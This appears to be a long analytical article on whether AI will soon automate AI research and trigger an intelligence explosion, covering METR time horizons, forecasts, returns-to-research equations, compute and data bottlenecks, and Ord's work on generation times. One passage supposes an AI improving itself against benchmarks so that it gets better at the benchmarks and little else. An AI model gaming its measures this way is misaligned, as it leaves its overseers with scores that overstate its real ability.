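In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that real work inside the labs contradicts the benchmark. He estimates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the company's own to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. By his account, projections based on METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

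Those projections are for newer models that METR's chart doesn't cover. Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon on the chart was four hours, 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The difference between specialists and ordinary programmers could explain most, though not all, of that gap.

More importantly, he claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon lengthened far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's published success rates suggest that this depends on how reliable we require agents to be. If we fit the usual S-shaped curve to the rates for March and October, the task length at which agents succeed half the time rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation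 is crude, since it uses just two points for each month and the 80 percent values lie outside their range. But it shows how both sides could be right, since agents now finish many more long tasks but may still fail at short ones nearly as often as they did in March.

The date of automation depends heavily on which of these trends matters. If agents that succeed 50 percent of the time are good enough, their time horizon must double roughly nine times to grow from about two hours to 1,000. At five months per doubling, it would reach 1,000 hours in the middle of 2030. If research needs agents that succeed 80 percent of the time, the horizon must double about twelve times to grow from 16 minutes to 1,000 hours. It would have to double every ten months to get there within the decade, and it has probably grown more slowly than that since March.

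A lab can use unreliable agents if it can easily check their results. This is often possible in AI research, because much of the work consists of raising or lowering a metric. Unreliability is worst for work without such a metric.

### Judging which ideas matter

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The questions were unpublished, so the agents were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. The team repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got a similar outcome.

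Two cases can't establish a success rate, and both companies have released stronger models since July. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the failure is informative because something other than engineering held the agents back.

An experiment at Anthropic on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one had a much better result. Researchers were scored on how much of the gap between a poorly supervised model and a well-trained one they could close. Two people closed 23 percent of it in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, a kind of weakness that a score can miss.

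METR's newest tests also suggest that models struggle with some open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though some of their other abilities were still improving exponentially. Kapoor, one of the two computer scientists who see AI as a normal technology, told reporters that the failures on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

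The usual explanation is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program's tests. A choice of research direction is harder to reward because it may take a year to show results, and even then it's hard to know whether another direction would have been better.

Models' judgement also seems to be improving, though the evidence is weaker than it is for coding. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, and asked various Claude models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 64 percent. Because the test covered only bad choices by the researchers, it doesn't show that the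 model is the better researcher, and the improvement over five months is more informative than the score.

The OpenAI researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. Infobae reports that some of them developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for much longer, while others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop".

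Anthropic argues that research taste may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could do nearly all of the work while people chose the directions. That would satisfy the premise that AI does *most* AI research, even if models never developed good taste, but not the stronger premise that AI does *all* of it. The argument also leaves open how much the remaining human work would slow progress.

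### What forecasters expect

Forecasters give different dates partly because they are predicting different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his forecast to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published its latest forecast on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which reacted to METR's findings at Anthropic. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the update went too far. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On Metaculus, a forecasting website, about 1,900 people had answered the question below by July.

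| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Chance by late 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | An AI builds a better version of itself with no human help | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | Over 60% |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | Over 50% |
| Zvi | The same | Under 50% in 2027, but probable by the end of 2028 | Over 50% |
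| Metaculus | The first general AI system | Median of October 2032 | Over 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Under 40% |

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel would agree such an AI exists before 2100, and their median chance of that was 80 percent. They therefore gave about a 40 percent chance by 2050, half of 80 percent, and must have given less by 2036. The 40 percent figure is approximate because it combines medians from two questions. The institute's superforecasters gave a similar median date, 2047.

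The experts were also forecasting something much more demanding than automated AI research. An AI could replace every researcher at OpenAI and still be worse at accounting or law than the top tenth of accountants or lawyers. Someone could therefore accept the 2050 date and still expect automated AI research by 2036. The Metaculus question is not specifically about AI research either, so only Clark, Lifland's group and Zvi are forecasting roughly what the argument depends on. All of them already took an intelligence explosion seriously, and Clark works for a company that is trying to automate its research.

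#### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in the first year of their scenario had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised this to about 75 percent, which still meant their predictions had been too aggressive, though not by a huge amount.

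They then made the opposite mistake and were too cautious. In August, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. They now infer a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's report. Others were too cautious too. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

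Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved a lot. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, has AI automating all coding by early 2027. At the start of 2026, his median for that milestone was late 2029, and by April it was mid-2028. In August he gave a 50 percent chance that AI would surpass human researchers, a harder milestone, before 2029. He now expects that to happen in 2027. It's reasonable to revise a forecast when new evidence comes in, but we can't use forecasts that move by a year or more within a few months to determine whether to expect automation in 2027 or 2029.

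Lifland and colleagues published the November forecast in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their largest reason for changing their forecast was METR's report, whose best evidence is secret. Their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several of those dates depend on a recent trend at one company continuing.

The more sceptical experts have a poor record too. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect automation earlier than the panel does, though AI looks strongest on benchmarks.

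All of this makes it more likely than not that AI will do most AI research by 2036. The main reason this forecast might be wrong is that agents could stay unreliable on work that is hard to check. The case for 2027 is much weaker. Lifland's group also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, so if the labs agreed to pause, 2027 could pass without automated research even if the group was right about the technology.

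## Whether automated research would keep accelerating

AI could automate all AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Automation would give a company far more research labour, but improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Progress would keep accelerating only if the labour grew fast enough to make up for this. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation to work out under what conditions it would.

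### The feedback loop as an equation

The equation is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which that quality rises. E is the amount of research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each time the software doubles in quality, a team of fixed size improves it half as fast in percentage terms.

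Before automation, a company raises E mainly by hiring people. After full automation, the researchers are software. An improvement that halves the computing power each one needs lets the company run twice as many on the same computers, so E rises in proportion to A. Chan and colleagues assume E also rises in proportion to A when an improvement makes the AI researchers more capable instead of more efficient, though they admit this may be wrong.

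With E proportional to A, the software's percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so whether it rises or falls as the software improves depends on whether λ is greater than β. Researchers usually compare the two as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call r the returns to research effort. The growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, one doubling of effort produces one and a half doublings of quality. After full automation, the workforce also grows by one and a half doublings, which then produce even more doublings of quality.

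In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (90 percent interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71. The central values all favour acceleration, but two of the three intervals extend well below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions are "shakier than most people realize".

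### Two cases, month by month

Averaged across the three subfields, these central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Chan and colleagues use these averages to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

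They assume that software quality initially doubles in 4.5 months, because software improvements now seem to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability in about that time. For growth to become ten times as fast, quality has to double about 8.5 times (the base-2 logarithm of 10, divided by 0.39). They round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months because each is faster than the last. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

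The table compares this with a case in which λ is 1 and β is 1.2, so r is about 0.83. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists that value for computer chess. Because λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before.

| Doubling of software quality | Months if λ − β = 0.39 | Months if λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
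| Second | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Third | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine together | 17 | 75 |

In both cases the software ends up 512 times better. In the second case this takes more than six years, and by the end it is improving at less than a third of its original pace.

The tenfold acceleration in the first case applies only to software. A simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute. If that is right and compute stopped growing, tenfold faster software progress would make AI as a whole improve about five times as fast as it does now.

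The value of λ in the first case also looks too high. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the gain to a factor of two at most. Tadepalli, for example, assumes that λ can't exceed 1. One possible explanation is that compute grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimate includes gains that came from compute. If we set λ to 1 and lower β to keep r the same, growth takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the pace also depends on the separate values of λ and β.

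Both cases also assume that r stays constant while the software improves several hundredfold. In the accelerating case, a constant r would lead to infinite quality after about 19 months, which no real system could reach. Physical limits on computing must eventually bring r below 1, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### A workforce of millions

The table starts from today's pace, but full automation could make research much faster immediately by giving a company far more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate how many from OpenAI's computing capacity, which is enough to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If each run counts as one working day, that capacity amounts to 20 million working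 days of research per day. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ now.

This estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models. If it needed a hundred times as many tokens for a day's work, the central figure would fall to 200,000. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research and none for customers. But even if the workforce started small, it could grow quickly. The price of running a model of a given ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, though some of this comes from cheaper hardware. Chan and colleagues expect the present pace of efficiency improvement to multiply an automated workforce a hundredfold within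 months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

A fast start could matter as much as r. Suppose full automation immediately made software research ten times as fast as it is today. Even in the fading case, with λ − β at −0.2, nine doublings would take about seven and a half months, compared with more than three years at today's pace. So an intelligence explosion could still happen with r below 1, though it would slow down as it went.

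Christiano's forecast, that six months of fully automated research could produce more progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, also depends on a fast start. Tadepalli cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in language models doubled about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, efficiency would have doubled about thirteen times since the Transformer. Thirteen doublings would take about 18 months in Chan's example, or roughly six months if automation tripled the pace at the start and r stayed as high as Chan and colleagues assume.

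Chan and colleagues argue that a larger workforce would matter, pointing out that progress would probably slow dramatically if the labs had a tenth as many researchers. With so few, a lab would have computers sitting idle. But if it had millions of AI researchers, most of them might be waiting for a computer on which to test their ideas. So the slowdown doesn't imply that a thousand times as many researchers would speed progress up dramatically.

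### Why r could be higher or lower

The estimates of r come from years in which compute was growing very fast, so they may count as software progress some gains that depended on larger computers. The Transformer, for example, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Tadepalli cites an analysis that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If later improvements also need ever-larger training runs, r would be much lower once compute stopped growing.

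*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replies that labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have larger computers every year, and so had little reason to look for anything else. AI researchers with a fixed supply of compute might concentrate on methods that make better use of small training runs. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the last decade how many such methods exist.

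Other errors would make the true r higher than the estimates. Most estimates leave out post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or agent, and the software that lets models use tools. They may also undervalue better researchers. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Radford, which seems unlikely. If more researchers can't make up for less talent, making automated researchers smarter could speed up progress more than the equation predicts.

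The way researchers count labour could bias r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a subfield. Suppose quality quadruples while the number of authors doubles. Output has then doubled twice and input once, so r appears to be 2. But if people in neighbouring fields also contributed, and the true research workforce quadrupled, r was only 1.

The estimates also measure how cheaply a company can train a model, but the loop depends on how many AI researchers the company can employ, which depends on how cheaply it can run a model. Economists have also mostly tested these equations on industries that grow by a few percent a year, and growth in an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

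### Compute for experiments

Twenty million automated researchers would have to share the computers that a few thousand people use today. This might not matter much if good ideas can replace large experiments, but if every good idea needs a large experiment, most of the extra researchers would add nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and research labour can replace each other, using data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Researchers became more expensive relative to compute over this period, and the labs used more compute per employee. The size of that response gives an estimate of the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are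 complements, so adding one without the other soon stops helping.

Their answer depends on how they measure compute. When they use the raw amount, they estimate that σ is 2.58, and software research could accelerate under the same condition as before, that λ is greater than β. When they count the number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of its best model, they estimate that σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

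Calculations became much cheaper during those years, but the number a frontier model needed grew even faster. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold while the number needed rises a thousandfold, a full-scale experiment costs a hundred times as much. A lab that spends more of its budget on compute might therefore be replacing expensive people with cheap calculations, or it might be paying for experiments it can't avoid.

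If the second version is right, a software-driven explosion would require improvements to get easier to find as the software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

The evidence for either version is thin. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, in which experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent. Being wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't affect the result, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort it.

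The more optimistic version also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, their σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their alternative tests as giving similar results, but this one puts σ below the critical threshold of 1.

#### Ways around the shortage

The main reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. They already use patterns in small training runs to predict how larger ones will turn out. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale were just as informative, a lab could run a thousand times as many. This would raise the limit on progress, but a lab with a fixed amount of compute could still run only so many experiments. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

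Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. That helps if the lab can keep learning from experiments on models no better than its earlier ones. The benefit disappears if it has to test ideas on models close to its current best, because the same algorithms let it train a better frontier model with all of its compute, and the models it experiments on then have to be better as well.

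A compute bottleneck might still allow an enormous acceleration. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, finds in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that if compute and research labor are moderately complementary, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Five years of progress at today's pace would then take two months. If the two were perfect complements (a σ of zero), the same workforce would make no difference.

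The ratio of compute to researchers at the labs has changed enormously without a shortage of either halting progress, which is evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck. This evidence is weaker for experiments near the frontier, because frontier models have grown along with the labs' supply of compute.

Compute would also probably keep growing during an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow more than fivefold during the 17 months of Chan's example. Better AI could also bring in more revenue to buy chips. The acceleration would then come from more compute as well as better software, but people would have just as little time to respond.

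Labs could settle much of this by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Data

Developers have trained language models largely on text from the internet. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of this text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress. People can write more examples for models to imitate, but they may struggle to do so for tasks that AI already does better than they do.

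In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, developers have partly solved this by letting models learn from their own successful attempts. AI research can work similarly, because an agent can change training code, measure whether the resulting model improves, and try again. In biology, checking an answer might mean growing cells for a week, which a faster model can't speed up.

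An intelligence explosion could be lopsided. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to keep improving itself. AI might therefore become extraordinarily good at writing training code and solving mathematical problems while improving slowly at running a company or designing a drug. In the worst case for the labs, an AI that improved itself against benchmarks would get better at the benchmarks and not much else.

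A lopsided explosion would fall short of the superintelligence that most lab researchers fear, but it could still be dangerous, for example because programming skill helps with hacking. Cunningham and colleagues also think narrow progress could spread, because an AI searching for better training methods might discover one that lets models learn from far fewer examples. A model that needed only a few examples of good drug design would depend much less on slow experiments.

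### Tasks that resist automation

If AI did nine weeks' worth of a ten-week research project instantly, the remaining week of human work would still limit a lab to ten times its former pace. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest part of the work comes to determine the speed of the whole. But the human part may shrink. If AI kept taking over half of the remaining human work every six months, the limit on the lab's pace would double every six months too.

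Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical paper on software and hardware research by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026). The four found that automation could in principle set off an explosion despite bottlenecks like these if it advanced quickly enough in both areas, but their finding doesn't establish whether it will.

Tadepalli tries to use data to answer whether automated research would keep accelerating. He doesn't assume that AI ever takes over all research. In his model, an explosion happens only if AI both takes over the remaining human tasks and becomes cheaper to run quickly enough. If running costs fall too slowly, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. If AI gets cheaper but takes over tasks too slowly, the company has a huge AI workforce that is still waiting for people to do their part.

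He measures the first by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of METR's tasks. He concludes that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work, so less than 7 percent would be left after three doublings. He measures the second by comparing how fast AI has become more efficient, about 2.5-fold a year, with how fast the labs' staff has grown, about 2.4-fold a year.

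Tadepalli turns each measurement into a number like r, which has to exceed 1 for research to keep accelerating. The number for taking over tasks is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The number for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from plausible ranges for every input, both numbers exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

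The result depends most on how fast AI is becoming more efficient. The four estimates he uses range from about 9 percent to more than threefold a year. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

The 3.45 figure probably understates how much human bottlenecks would slow research. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. Some research tasks, such as judging which idea is worth pursuing, seem to be hard for reasons other than length, and a model with a longer time horizon won't necessarily be better at them. He also leaves out the compute that experiments need. But he doesn't account for the acceleration that could come from AI with much better research judgement than any human.

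Automation could also help with only some parts of AI development. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. Total compute use falls by slightly less than half, and further improvements to that process can save little more. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short-lived gain a growth spurt. To people inside a lab, its first months might look just like the beginning of an explosion.

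### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether AI is already useful enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks. A model gains about one point when algorithms become 15 percent more efficient. They set the returns to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. After a 15 percent improvement, a lab therefore needs about 15 percent more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. If a model that is one point better increases research effort by more than that, progress accelerates by itself.

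Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point adds about 9 percent to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain. If it was really twofold, each point adds about 4 percent.

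But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced all of the fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising.

The threshold is uncertain too. If we replace their returns of 1 with Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold drops to about 8 percent, which the 9 percent estimate already exceeds. But the threshold could also be higher than 15 percent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms aren't improving correspondingly faster, returns are below 1, which raises the threshold. The loop probably doesn't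 sustain itself yet, but the numbers are too rough to tell how far it is from doing so.

One experiment suggests that adding more AI labour may soon stop helping. Programmers compete to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and METR compared how much progress people and AI agents make on this task for the same money. Each 1 percent improvement by people costs about $2,500. An agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress had more or less stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where the agent takes the low ones quickly and can't reach the rest. METR's result for the agent comes from a single run, and a more capable model might make further progress.

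The speed-up METR found at Anthropic in November, to very roughly twice the earlier pace, is faster than forecasters expected. Cunningham and colleagues report that in an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert saw a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster saw an 8 percent chance. Anthropic may be well on the way to that tripling three years early, though METR's finding covers only one company and doesn't measure quite the same thing.

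But a lab could work at twice its old pace for years without the loop sustaining itself, if newer models helped its researchers no more than the current ones do. Naam's claim that OpenAI's agents have been slow to become reliable on longer tasks is consistent with this. Labs could test it by giving a random group of their researchers a newer model than the rest, and repeating the trial with each release. If the newer model's advantage per point on the index kept growing, the danger would also grow that research would soon accelerate without more people or chips.

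## How abrupt the acceleration could be

In Chan's accelerating example, the first nine doublings of software quality take 17 months. If the equation still held after that, the next nine would take about a month and a half, and the nine after that about four days. On a graph, the curve steepens until it is vertical.

No real system could reach infinity, but it matters whether AI could follow this curve part of the way, because so much of the growth comes in the last few weeks. Ord concluded in August 2026 that a vertical rise is harder to achieve than such equations suggest.

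### Faster than exponential, but never vertical

Ord writes the usual equation as:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the AI's capability or efficiency, and k is a constant. Ord's r is the exponent on A and equals 1 + λ − β, so it is different from the returns to research effort, which is also written r. If the exponent is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. With any exponent above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

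Economists use this form largely because it is convenient. Ord replaces it with dA/dt = f(A), where f can be almost any function. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ (1/f(A)) dA, from the starting level A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite and f(A) stays above zero, the curve goes vertical at time t*. If the integral is infinite, the curve never goes vertical, however steep it gets.

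Ord's main example of a steep curve that never goes vertical is dA/dt = A·log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A rises by only a fixed amount each time A doubles, so the doubling times shrink slowly. If A starts at 2 and time is measured in years, the tenth doubling takes about a tenth of a year and the hundredth about a hundredth. Because the sum of a half, a third, a quarter and so on has no limit, A never becomes infinite in a finite time. It reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four.

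This kind of growth could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose slowly with their number, in proportion to log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation to ones that go vertical, because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord admits that this growth requires narrow conditions. Replacing log A with its square makes the curve go vertical again, and a little duplicated work among the researchers could make growth much slower.

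### The time for one turn of the loop

AI improves in steps, because a new model can't help build its successor until it exists. Accounting for this makes growth that is faster than exponential but short of vertical look much more likely. Ord calls the time from one model to the next the generation time.

He compares it to the squeal of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, usually too short to notice, so a smooth curve describes the sound well enough. A smooth curve is less suitable for AI if each step takes months.

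Suppose each generation of models takes three months and brings a larger gain than the last. The first new model is twice as capable as its predecessor, and the next three bring gains of 4, 8 and 16 times, so capability rises 1,024-fold in a year. In the second year, gains of 32, 64, 128 and 256 times multiply capability by another 67 million. Yet the curve never becomes vertical, because only four generations fit into a year and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for any fixed generation time, however large the gains.

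If the generations take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, infinitely many fit into six months. The gains no longer have to be large. If capability starts at 100 points and each generation adds just one, it still passes any given level before the six months are over.

Ord proves that a vertical rise in a loop of this kind requires two things. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to an infinite one:

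T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

However large the gains, the curve won't go vertical if generation times shrink too slowly. If the generations took 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on, the total time would be infinite.

If each generation took half as long to develop as the one before, the tenth would have to take about four hours and the twentieth about 15 seconds, including all training and testing. Ord thinks it is highly unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore expects that if growth is faster than exponential, it still won't approach infinity within a finite time.

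But this is not very reassuring, because even in the case with fixed three-month generations, capability would rise about two million-fold in eighteen months. Ord himself warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve doesn't change. If everything happened ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take one year.

He thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Growth would first be faster than exponential, as automation shortened the generation time from human to machine speed. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would become exponential again, but much faster than before, and would eventually level off. For example, if each generation doubles capability, cutting the generation time from a year to a month raises annual growth from 2-fold to 4,096-fold. The minimum generation time would therefore matter more to people than whether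 growth is technically exponential.

#### What a graph can't tell us

A vertical rise would be hard to predict from a graph of capability. In the case with three-month generations, capability's doubling time falls from three months to one and a half, then to one month, then to about three weeks. The generation time stays the same throughout, but the curve looks like the start of a vertical rise. Ord points out that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question, because the condition for a vertical rise depends on the whole curve. He suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times.

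A graph could also rise vertically without anything dramatic happening. METR's time horizon is a bit like the average time a machine runs before it breaks down, so it would become infinite if an AI went from completing 99 percent of a set of tasks to completing all of them, however long they were. That AI might still be poor at creative work or at learning from a few examples.

### What sets the generation time

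Some loops can take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Other loops are much slower, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

The longest unavoidable wait in developing a new model seems to be the main training run, which takes three months or more. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months, because a company planning a longer run would do better to wait and start a shorter one with improved chips and algorithms.

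The nine-month limit would shrink if progress sped up. Epoch's central estimate is 8.6 months, assuming that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips offer 1.35 times as much computing for the money. A simple formula for the best run length in years, 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35), gives the same answer, about 0.72. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the formula would give about one month. A company would have a strong reason to shorten its training runs during an intelligence explosion, since a nine-month run would produce a model that was obsolete by the time it was finished. But it might need more chips to make up for the shorter training time.

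Training is only part of the time it takes to develop a new generation of models. Suppose a company spends six months on research, three on training and one on testing and approval. If AI makes the research five times as fast, the total falls from ten months to 5.2, or about half. Even if the research took no time, the total would be four months.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a similar guess for AI progress as a whole: research labour would have to be about five times as fast to double its pace. Anthropic's own estimate implies that labour would have to be about 40 times as fast. This large disagreement shows how little anyone knows about which steps would limit progress.

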